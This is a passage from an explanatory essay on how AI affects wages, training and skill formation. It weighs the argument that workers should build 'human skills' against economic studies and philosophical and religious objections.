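In a simple version, f is the worker's skill divided by the skill required, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a good headline requires a skill of 10, and one copywriter has 10 while another has 5. The stronger writer produces twice as much and can earn twice as much. A tool that doubles γ doubles both writers' output, so the ratio stays the same. But if a tool suggests headlines and lowers the required skill to 6, the weaker writer's output rises from 50% of the stronger writer's to 83%. The stronger writer's pay advantage shrinks from 100% to 20%, even though that writer's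 skill hasn't changed and both still write headlines.

In several experiments with language models, less skilled people gained the most, which fits this pattern. Simplification could also explain the shift towards price on Upwork. If clients expect any competent freelancer with a model to turn in similar work, they have little reason to pay more for a better one.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated their model from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, and used language models to rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%. The ratio between the wages of high earners (at the 90th percentile) and low earners (at the 10th) falls by 24%, mainly because AI simplifies tasks. The return to skill falls, and verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs.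 When they translated skills into university subjects, engineering and architecture gained value, while law, political science and philosophy lost it. This contradicts the forecast that a liberal arts degree will pay better in an economy with widespread AI.

These predictions depend on who adopts AI, and less skilled workers have been slower to do so. When Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of adopting it, the predicted gain in average wages dropped from 28% to 0.3%, and the predicted fall in the wage ratio shrank to 15%.

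Simplification can affect human skills too. In one of the experiments they cite, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, an AI tool suggested replies to customer-support agents during their conversations with customers. The less skilled agents gained the most. An employer whose software suggests tactful replies has less reason to pay extra for an agent who can write them unaided.

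## Whether people can build these skills

A skill that employers will pay for helps only the people who can acquire it, and premise 4 of the human-skills argument assumes that workers can. The abilities that advocates recommend consist largely of tacit knowledge, which most people learn by doing simple jobs beside someone who already has it. Gilman warned that those jobs would be among the first to disappear.

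### How juniors pay for their training

Routine tasks are worth little individually, but together they teach the judgment that a senior job requires. McKinsey Quarterly gives the example of Peggy Olson in the television series *Mad Men*, who rose from assistant to copy chief at an advertising agency because routine work kept her "in the room where judgment was practiced". A junior copywriter might learn the same way, by writing forty product descriptions, hearing why a client rejected nine of them, and watching a senior colleague keep a client who was about to leave. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists password resets, basic contract review and standard computer code as work of this kind.

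Firms are already hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, but newcomers could learn less even if hiring recovered. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that technology can change which experts novices work with. If the best agencies stopped taking juniors and weaker ones took them instead, employment figures would not change, but the next generation would learn from worse teachers.

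The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have studied the bargain behind such jobs. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, trainees usually can't afford to buy their training and can't make a binding promise to pay for it later. In exchange for training, they do dull tasks for less than those tasks are worth to the firm. Rayo says "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing" because AI now does such tasks almost for free.

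AI also has an opposite effect, because it can make a fully trained person more productive. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the two effects by dividing the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the firm as before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

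A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $100,000 of work a year, the interest rate is 10%, and a trainee works unpaid until the firm has taught them everything. The trainee can leave at any time and earn whatever their knowledge is worth elsewhere. To keep them, the firm has to teach slowly, so that there is always enough left to learn. Their yearly output after t years is then

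x = X · e^(−r(T−t))

where X is the output of a fully trained person, r is the interest rate and T is the length of the training. In today's money, all the trainee's work together is worth T · X · e^(−rT) to the firm. That is highest when T = 1/r, which is ten years here, and the trainee then starts at X/e, or about $37,000 a year. If AI alone can do less than that, it makes no difference. If it can do more, the firm has to teach the trainee up to AI's level at once, and has less left to trade for their work.

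| Yearly value of what AI does alone | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the trainee's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $37,000 | Over 2.72 | 10 years | $368,000 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $347,000 |
| $80,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | $179,000 |
| $90,000 | 1.11 | 1.1 years | $95,000 |

If supervising a trainee costs $200,000 in partners' time, the firm will take one on in the first two cases but not in the last two. But if AI does $50,000 of work alone and also doubles a trained lawyer's output to $200,000, the ratio rises to 4 and a ten-year traineeship is worth about $736,000 to the firm. Rayo calls this a race between the two effects. The copywriter's prospects look worse than the lawyer's, because a model's draft of a product description may be worth nearly as much as an expert's.

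### Why firms may stop training people they will all need

Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* why firms might let this happen even though they will all need experts later. The economist Gary Becker showed that firms are reluctant to pay for skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the worker once they are trained. Suppose an agency spends $50,000 training a copywriter, who is then worth $30,000 a year more to any agency in the city. The agency has to raise the copywriter's pay by about $30,000 or lose them, so it never gets its $50,000 back. Every agency would rather hire people whom others have trained, but if they all do, there will soon be no trained copywriters to hire.

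Firms used to avoid this problem because juniors' work paid for their training. Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does the review, the firm itself has to pay for the training.

A firm that stops training may see no harm for years. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, simulated a firm whose AI tools cover a growing share of its work. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts running short of senior staff. By 2035 it has lost 1.5%, and by 2050 about 9%. The dates are illustrative, because the simulation assumes that people gain tacit ability only by practising without AI on work that has consequences, and Catrinescu has no measured figure for how fast AI takes over tacit work. The delay is plausible, though, since today's seniors will go on working for decades.

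Rayo and Garicano suggest that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after their training, governments could share the cost, or competing firms could train people jointly. Singapore, for example, refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training. Under each of these remedies, someone has to pay training costs that juniors used to cover with their own work.

Another option is to change what beginners practise on. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* sketches a call-centre career path in which workers start by answering calls, move on to difficult cases, then check quality and design the AI's conversations, and finally supervise operations. Juniors would learn by correcting the AI's work. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such a path or just hire fewer juniors. The path's success also depends on whether people learn much from working with a model.

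### Learning with a model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor version, designed with input from teachers, that gave hints rather than answers, and a third had only textbooks and other usual resources. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor version than in the third group. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, because they had used it as a crutch. The tutor version largely avoided this harm.

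AI tools at work usually aren't set up to protect the user's learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, about four points out of 27, and was not significantly faster on the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without the assistant had made more errors and had to fix them.

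Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with the assistant by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
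| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the high scorers may have been more curious or able to begin with. Still, the programmers who asked about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over the whole job.

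Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some of the students could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Those who had used AI to explain things kept their gains, but the few who had it write for them lost their lead in essay quality once they had to write unaided.

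The studies may disagree partly because they gave participants different instructions. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly by results. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, for a fixed fee. Most jobs are more like the programmers' situation, because employers want the work done and seldom test what workers have learned from it. Workers who want to build skill while using a model may have to work more slowly than their employers would like.

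Other trials mostly support the distinction between asking for help and asking for answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a set of trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved performance while people had it and harmed it afterwards. The later harm was 0.42 standard deviations, so a typical person from the AI group did better than only about a third of the other group. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

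Experience may also affect who builds these skills. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Catrinescu, however, describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres which suggests that experienced people can also lose a skill by using it less. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres began using an AI system to spot growths. The share in which doctors found a growth that could turn cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may have caused the drop.

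These experiments measured mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and essay writing, mostly within a week, and none tested a human skill in the advocates' sense. Someone who lets a model write every awkward email to a client may get worse at dealing with clients, much as the students did worse in mathematics, but that is a guess. Giving the leadership test with AI teammates to the same people before and after a year of working with a model could help check it.

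### From producing to checking

Many workers will spend more of their time checking what models produce. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this is happening to freelancers and that they will lose their skills as a result. In interviews, freelancers reported that clients now generate routine work themselves, notice that it sounds machine-written, and hire someone to fix it for less than they used to pay for original work. A writer who used to improve by writing now spends those hours removing a model's mistakes. Rajpal calls this loss of skill through lack of practice deskilling.

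Translators went through this earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly paid them to correct machine drafts, at a lower rate than for translation. But correcting a fluent draft that is subtly wrong can take more care than translating from scratch. Rajpal expects this work to disappear as models improve. By then, someone who had spent years on it would have lost their skill at translating and learned no new skill to replace it.

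*From Producing to Validating* is a position paper that draws on earlier research and on interviews Rajpal has not yet published. It does not measure anyone's skill over time. Its argument also assumes that people learn little from checking. The programmers who had the assistant write code and then questioned it closely did best on the quiz. This suggests people can learn from checking if they take the time to understand what they are checking, but freelancers who are paid less for each correction have a reason to hurry.

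The programmers' results raise a different problem for the Indian call-centre path and similar plans. The skill that suffered most in the experiment was finding errors, which people need to supervise a model. Beginners who start by correcting AI may not yet know enough to notice its mistakes.

### What retraining has done for exposed workers

People who lose a job can also train for another one. The best evidence comes from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, an American programme that pays for training for workers who have lost their jobs or have low incomes. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matched each trainee with a similar person from an occupation similarly exposed to AI who had received only help with job-hunting, giving 108,215 matched pairs from 2012 to 2023.

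Trainees from occupations exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter after their courses than the people they were matched with. That was a gain of roughly 15% on the average participant's earlier earnings of about $10,000 a quarter. Trainees who aimed for jobs highly exposed to AI gained only about $1,040, and trainees from less exposed occupations gained more than either group.

In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute this mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses in skills that complement AI. These results are encouraging for retraining but give little support to the practical version of the human-skills argument. The courses included nursing degrees and data analysis with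 Microsoft Office, and the people who gained most seem to have changed occupation rather than become better communicators in the one they had.

Hyman and colleagues counted only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters before the programme and the three after. They therefore left out anyone who trained and still couldn't find work, and they did not measure the gain after nine months. Karen Ni, one of the four researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of the trainees were displaced workers from the lower part of the income distribution, so the results do not mean that everyone should take a course.

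A newer study is less encouraging. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examined 23 million participation records from the same programme for 2017–2023. It found that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and that many returned to their old field. It also suggests that wages may have risen partly because participants were recovering from an unusually bad spell. Hyman and colleagues account for this by comparing trainees with other job seekers who had also lost income.

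The two studies also describe different people. Hyman and colleagues counted only about 1.67 million spells of occupational training over a longer period, so most of the 23 million records must come from people who got some other kind of help. People who complete a course may often move to a safer occupation even if few job centre visitors do.

The workers who most need help building these skills may be the least able to benefit from it. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate that 6.1 million Americans, about 4.2% of the workforce they studied, work in occupations highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt. Most are in clerical and administrative jobs.

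### A hundred applicants and sixty jobs

Even if training helps each person who takes it alone, it may not help when everyone takes it. Suppose 100 people apply for 60 equally good copywriting jobs, and employers prefer applicants who have taken a course in dealing with clients. One applicant can improve their chances by taking the course, but if all 100 take it, 40 will still not get one of the jobs.

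| People who take the course | Chance of a job with the course | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60% |
| 30 | 100% | 43% |
| 60 | 100% | 0% |
| 80 | 75% | 0% |
| 100 | 60% | – |

Suppose 100 people compete for 60 jobs, and employers first hire those who have taken a $3,000 course. If 30 people take the course, all of them get jobs, and the other 70 compete for the remaining 30. If everybody takes it, each person has the same 60% chance as before, and 40 people are still out of work. The group has spent $300,000 without creating any jobs. But nobody can safely refuse, because the one person without the course would have no chance of being hired.

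The arms-race objection to the human-skills argument also affects how to read the evidence on retraining. Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with job seekers who had no training. If some trainees took jobs that those people would otherwise have got, the comparison overstates what training does for workers as a group. Koca (2025) models a similar effect in how people choose occupations. A worker who leaves an exposed occupation limits their own losses but adds competition for everyone already in the occupation they move to. People new to the workforce already face such competition. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026 came from people with more than ten years' experience, more than from any other group.

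The usual reply is that the number of jobs is not fixed. If the course makes copywriters better at their work, agencies can offer more for the same money, so clients may order more and agencies may need more people. Suppose the course raises each copywriter's output by 20%, pay stays the same, and agencies pass the saving on to clients. Whether there are still 60 jobs then depends on how much more clients order at the lower price.

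| Extra orders for each 1% cut in price | Jobs after everyone trains |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| About 0.5% | 55 |
| 1% | 60 |
| About 1.7% | 68 |

So the reply holds when a 1% cut in price brings in more than 1% more orders. Where clients want a fixed amount of copy, fewer copywriters are needed as their skills improve, so training everyone reduces the number of jobs. Even in the best case here, 32 of the 100 have no job.

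People must also remain necessary for the extra work. Steele and Cruz (2026) write in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that efficiency raises demand for workers when customers respond strongly to lower prices and technology cannot easily replace the workers. Their examples of easy replacement include chatbots that write website marketing copy. The 60 copywriters will not get the extra work if the agencies' clients can order it from a model.

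Steele and Cruz also describe a study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs of nearly 22,000 firms. The firms that spent the most on AI tools increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level jobs, including sales and customer service. But they spent only about $33 a month per employee, and Steele and Cruz doubt that so little money caused so much growth. It seems likelier that firms which were growing anyway also bought AI, so the study isn't good evidence that AI can create work for beginners.

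Some human skills are also more competitive than others. A team leader who divides work sensibly may help everyone produce more. But when two agencies pitch for the same account, one still loses even if both have sent their copywriters on a persuasion course. The arms-race objection is therefore much stronger against persuasion than against leadership, though advocates usually recommend the two together.

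Training also helps most where employers are short of workers. If there are 100 jobs and only 60 qualified applicants, someone who trains can fill an empty post without displacing anyone. In their 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from years when employers had the most trouble hiring. This fits the idea that trainees were filling vacancies, although the researchers themselves suggest that a course is a stronger signal when firms have to consider people they would normally turn away.

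### Choosing what to learn

A worker who accepts all this still has to decide what to study. Steele and Cruz compare six earlier rankings of occupations by exposure to AI, then add their own, based on what people asked Claude and ChatGPT to do in 2025. They list the two most exposed occupations under six of the rankings to show how much the results depend on the method.

| Basis of the ranking | Most exposed occupations |
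|---|---|
| Barriers to automation, such as social skill and dexterity (2017) | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| Wording of AI patents (2020) | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
| Ratings of human abilities (2021) | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner |
| Ratings of tasks by GPT-4 (2024) | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
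| Actual use of Claude and ChatGPT (2026) | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |

Frey and Osborne's 2017 ranking lists low-paid jobs as most at risk, while the four newest rankings mostly list better-paid jobs. A school-leaver who followed the 2017 advice and chose a well-paid office profession would have moved towards the work that is most exposed in later rankings.

Steele and Cruz respond by averaging five of the rankings, leaving out the 2017 one. Healthcare practice, which includes nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists, best combines higher pay with lower exposure. Jobs that need some training but no bachelor's degree, such as plumber or dental hygienist, make up the largest share of well-paid, less exposed jobs of any education level. Management, finance, law and education pay well but have above-average exposure, even though management and teaching,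 like nursing, draw on the human skills that advocates recommend.

Averaging the rankings cancels errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. All the rankings describe what AI could do, or what people used it for, at the time. For their own ranking, Steele and Cruz had to guess how much of each task AI could do from how often people used it for that task. They assumed that AI could take over only 5% of any task that nobody had asked Claude about in one week of August 2025, and 85% of the tasks fell into that group. They also note that people rarely used either tool for caring for others or negotiating, and consider this consistent with a natural human advantage. But people may not have tried using AI for these tasks yet, or may have had no product that made it easy.

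Nobody knows how long a skill will stay scarce, so it helps to work out how long it must stay scarce to repay the cost of learning it. A course that costs $15,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises earnings by $1,470 a quarter, pays for itself in about two and a half years. A four-year degree that costs $160,000 including lost pay, and raises earnings by $16,000 a year, takes ten years of work to repay. A student who starts the degree now would break even in fourteen years, and is betting on the labour market that far ahead. Nursing may be a good long-term bet, but a short course carries less risk if the forecasts are wrong.

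Rayo recommends learning general principles from several disciplines, because people who understand them can direct AI and judge the quality of its work. Garicano's "supervision threshold" is the skill level above which a person can oversee AI and below which they compete with it, and Garicano warns that it will probably keep rising. If the threshold stays at 50 on some scale, a student who starts at 20 and gains 5 points a year reaches it in six years. If it rises by 3 points a year, reaching it takes fifteen years, and if it rises by 5, the student never does.

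The threshold will rise faster in some fields than in others. If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps growing at the rate METR measured, it will double about thirteen times during a four-year computing degree, and no adviser could tell a new student which skills taught in the course will still require a person by graduation.

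## Objections to measuring people against machines

A student who can never reach Garicano's supervision threshold might solve that practical problem by choosing another field. Some critics reject the contest with machines altogether. They deny that anyone's worth depends on winning it, that individuals should bear the consequences of losing it, that AI has to develop as a rival to people, or that beating a machine is a good reason to learn something.

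### Worth is not a wage

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, criticises the way AI companies describe their goal in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor objects that this definition drops from intelligence everything that nobody pays for, such as playing with a child, and fears that people who hear it often enough will come to see themselves as slow and inefficient machines. Vallor also does not think that a system becomes "superhuman" by beating people at a long list of tasks, since nobody calls an aeroplane superhuman for travelling faster than any runner.

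At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or self-reflection could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. Bengio replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" Vallor concluded that they disagreed about people rather than about AI.

OpenAI's definition sets a target for a product, though, and a company can pursue it without believing that paid work is all people do. Vallor's evidence that the idea is changing how people see themselves comes mostly from exchanges like this one and from remarks in lecture halls and online forums. Vallor also defends people partly by listing what machines lack, above all consciousness and feeling. This defense still compares people with machines, and it would weaken if a future system turned out to feel something.

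Pope Leo XIV avoids this weakness by making no comparison in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI. He criticises the view that "every person must earn or justify his or her own worth" as "particularly insidious". That view is almost exactly the moral version of the human-skills argument. He holds that dignity does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth or achievements.

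Leo XIV distinguishes four senses of dignity. Moral dignity concerns how someone chooses to act, social dignity their living conditions and the respect they receive, and existential dignity how they see their own worth. These three can rise and fall. Ontological dignity belongs to every human being simply for existing, and nothing can reduce it. After rejections from forty agencies, the junior copywriter has worse living conditions and may well feel worthless, but on this view is worth as much as before.

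His reason is religious: God wills and loves each person. Readers who do not share his faith need another reason, and a thought experiment supplies one. Suppose that at midnight a company releases a model that does every task better than every person, including consoling, leading and judging. The moral version then leads to an odd conclusion:

1. People have worth only if they can do something better than machines.
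2. From midnight, nobody can do anything better than a machine.
3. So from midnight, nobody has any worth.

Suppose a worker's worth depends on having skills that language models lack, and that a model released at midnight matches all of a nurse's skills. The nurse would have worth at eleven o'clock and none at one, despite having the same patients, knowledge and kindness. The model is part of the supposition, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject the claim that worth depends on having skills that models lack.

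If a defender replies that machines will never get that far, people's worth depends on engineers continuing to fail, and it could still disappear in stages. If one model writes better than 60 of a city's 100 copywriters and the next writes better than 95, then 35 people lose whatever worth their writing gave them. A defender might instead appeal to comparative advantage, since a person can be relatively well placed to do some task even when machines do everything better. But having that advantage doesn't require outdoing a machine at anything, so premise 1 would still have to be dropped. If the defender says that effort is what counts, the comparison with machines becomes irrelevant.

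Supporters of the practical version of the argument can accept all of these objections, because they claim only that pay decides how most people live, not that it measures their worth. Tenants who can't pay their rent can be evicted, even though their dignity doesn't depend on their income.

Leo XIV considers work important, describing it as a normal path to maturity and fulfilment. He says that financial help for the poor cannot be the only response, because the goal is for people to live with dignity through their own work. If he is right, someone who loses a job to a model loses more than a wage. People who agree that a person's worth does not depend on their wage can therefore still disagree about what society owes people who have no wage. Some would be satisfied with a generous guaranteed income, but Leo XIV would want governments to make access to work a priority.

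### Who should pay for adapting

Under the human-skills argument, individual workers must change, although other people made most of the decisions that put their jobs at risk. Developers chose what to build, firms chose to buy it and to stop recruiting, and governments wrote the rules on tax and training. If those who impose a cost on others should bear at least part of it, workers should not pay for all of their own retraining.

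Leo XIV makes this objection in his discussion of unemployment. He asks firms introducing AI to take verifiable steps to protect employment, retrain workers and give them a say. He also wants firms to include job quality in their measures of success, and governments to make training available to everyone so that the cost of adaptation "does not fall solely on individuals".

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes an economic version of the objection. He compares two ventures that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but only the first also brings in payroll taxes and taxes on wages, so American tax law rewards firms for doing without staff.

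Suppose an agency can hire a copywriter for $60,000 or buy software that does the same work for $62,000. American employers also pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on a wage of that size, so the copywriter costs $64,590 and the agency buys the software. The copywriter would have to be about 4% more productive than the software to make up the difference. Advice to acquire better skills treats this as a shortcoming in the copywriter, but Congress could remove the disadvantage by changing the tax.

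The agency is not entirely to blame either. If its rivals use models to cut their prices, an agency that refuses may lose its clients, so firms can be in an arms race much like the one among job applicants. That shifts responsibility towards governments, which can change the rules for every firm at once. Leo XIV thinks that even governments need to cooperate across countries to do this, and that unions and cooperatives can no longer manage the change alone.

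The reply to this objection is that workers have to act before policy changes. A copywriter who graduates in June needs an income in July, and tax reform may take years or never come. Similarly, a person injured by a careless driver still has to do the physiotherapy, whoever pays for it. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that workers still have reason to follow the advice. But advice about human skills sometimes comes close to blaming workers for their situation, which is like telling the injured person that they should have been better at avoiding cars.

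Workers who act now can also act together. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023. Word processors saved them time, whereas AI threatened to devalue their skill at crafting stories. The agreement that ended the strike stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI. The writers won this by striking together, and none of them had to show that they could write better than a model.

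Screenwriters, however, have a strong union and a fairly small number of large employers. The Bangladeshi freelancers could not keep to their unwritten minimum price for a logo because clients could always find somebody who would work for less. A junior copywriter who may never have met the other applicants is in a similar position.

### AI as a rival or a tool

Even a fair division of costs would leave workers adapting to whatever developers build. Critics who think developers could build something else often begin with Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if its answers were indistinguishable from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that engineers have been trying to imitate people ever since, and that success could lead to what he calls the Turing Trap:

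1. Machines that can do what people do are good substitutes for them.
2. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, so more of the income goes to the owners of the machines.
3. Concentrated wealth brings concentrated political power.
4. Everyone else then lacks the power to change the arrangement.

A government could distribute the gains from a fully automated economy, but Brynjolfsson warns that the recipients would depend on the goodwill of those who control the technology. This complicates the objection about worth, because people might keep their full dignity in Leo XIV's sense but have no way to make anyone respect it.

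Brynjolfsson also thinks machines that imitate people produce less value than technology that lets people do new things, which he calls augmentation. He asks readers to imagine that engineers 3,500 years ago had automated every job in Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had all the pots and tunics they wanted, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below today's, because most modern wealth comes from goods that did not exist then.

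The example of automating ancient Greek jobs works because the imagined machines do only the work people already did. Machines that could also discover antibiotics and build hospitals would give the Greeks much better lives without employing any of them. If AI can do new tasks as well as old ones, augmentation may no longer produce more wealth than automation, and the case for it rests mainly on power and the value of work.

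David Autor (2024) suggests a better direction in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. He argues that AI could help more people do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts. His example is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicines. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary in 2022 was $125,900.

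Nurses and doctors, not AI, created the occupation of nurse practitioner in the 1960s. They set up training and certification and won changes to the law against opposition from the American Medical Association, though electronic records later helped. This supports the view that people can choose how work develops, and shows that doing so may take a lot of organising. Autor calls his thesis a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast.

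Autor's later work is more cautious about tools of this kind. In the 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by how they affect the value of workers' expertise.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at the same tasks | Electric cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Improves an existing machine | Better cable stripper | May rise or fall |
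| Takes over a task | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert people do an expert's task | Blood-oxygen sensor | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Creates new expert tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Rises |

They consider only the last kind unambiguously good for workers. The tools in Autor's 2024 essay mostly belong in the fourth row, which they now consider ambiguous. In one experiment he cited, professionals who used ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster, and the weakest writers among them did about as well as the typical writer without it. That helps weak writers get work, but it also means more competitors for a good copywriter.

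By October 2026 Autor was also worried about young professionals, who he said "need to beware of the illusion of competence" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). The students in Turkey did better while they had a chatbot and worse once they lost it, which fits his warning.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, thinks the 2026 definition of pro-worker AI from Acemoglu and colleagues contradicts itself. They want technology that expands what workers can do and also makes their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Gans says that by this test, universal schooling would not be clearly good for workers, since people who could read earned more when few others could.

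The complaint about the label "pro-worker" is fair, because workers are not one group and a tool that helps beginners may hurt veterans. It applies less to the analysis behind the label, since Acemoglu and colleagues say only that such tools have losers as well as winners.

Gans is more convincing in arguing that an AI tool's effect on workers is hard to predict. A tool that helps teachers plan lessons might lead schools to hire more teachers, or it might let many more people teach and so lower teachers' pay. Acemoglu and colleagues run into the same difficulty with two products. Empowerment Companion gives cleaners at an American social enterprise step-by-step guidance and checks their work, and Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little and that the employer's intention separates the two. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI”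 via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American think tank AEI, concludes that governments cannot steer AI to benefit workers, because its effects depend on millions of business decisions.

Governments have good reason not to pick particular products when the effects are unpredictable, but they can still correct incentives that favour automation. Acemoglu and colleagues describe one that should worry supporters of the human-skills argument. Suppose a team of experts produces $1 million of work a year and could earn $450,000 elsewhere. Their firm pays them $700,000 because it cannot manage without their knowledge, and it keeps $300,000. If the firm replaced the team with software that cost $500,000 and produced $900,000 of work, it would keep $400,000.

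The firm gains $100,000 by switching and the experts lose $250,000, so together they are $150,000 worse off. Workers who follow the advice to make themselves indispensable earn more, but they give their employer more reason to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

Developers' own measurements may also push them towards imitation. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, 2026) criticises the usual practice of testing whether AI beats people at separate tasks. According to *UpBench* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson have proposed "centaur evaluations" instead, in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. Developers who wanted to score well on such a test would have a reason to build tools that people can work with.

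Comparisons with people are still useful. METR measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take people, which gives workers and governments some warning of changes to come. A centaur test, which measures a person and a machine working together, could also show that the person adds nothing, as seems to have happened in chess. Society would then have to choose between getting the best results and keeping a role for people.

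Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement in most cases, because a replacement has to be nearly flawless, while a doctor can benefit from an imperfect tool. METR's 27-hour figure describes tasks that models complete only half the time, so it does not refute this argument. But each gain in reliability weakens the argument, and an employer who can check the work cheaply may not need a nearly flawless replacement.

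The main reply to this objection is that no single worker can choose the direction of AI. A copywriter has no say in what OpenAI builds, and can choose at most how to use the tools and perhaps which agency to work for. That is true, but the objection is addressed to voters, firms and research funders, not job-seekers. It conflicts with advising workers to build human skills only if governments treat that advice as a complete policy, paying for communication courses while keeping the taxes and incentives that favour replacing the people who take them.

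### Learning for the wrong reason

Advice to learn whatever machines do badly treats a skill as a way to earn money. It overlooks the rewards of the skill itself, which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated in his 1981 book *After Virtue*. He imagines a bright seven-year-old who has no interest in chess but plays for sweets, with extra sweets for winning. As long as only the sweets matter, the child has every reason to cheat. In time the child may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as analysis, imagination and the intensity of competition. Cheating would then deprive the child of the things they play for.

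MacIntyre calls money and status external goods. People can get them in many ways, and when one person has more, others often have less. Internal goods come only from taking part in an activity and learning to do it by its own standards. An excellent new way of painting enriches everyone who cares about painting. MacIntyre uses the word "practice" for cooperative activities that offer internal goods, including farming, architecture, physics and music. He does not count bricklaying or planting turnips as practices on their own.

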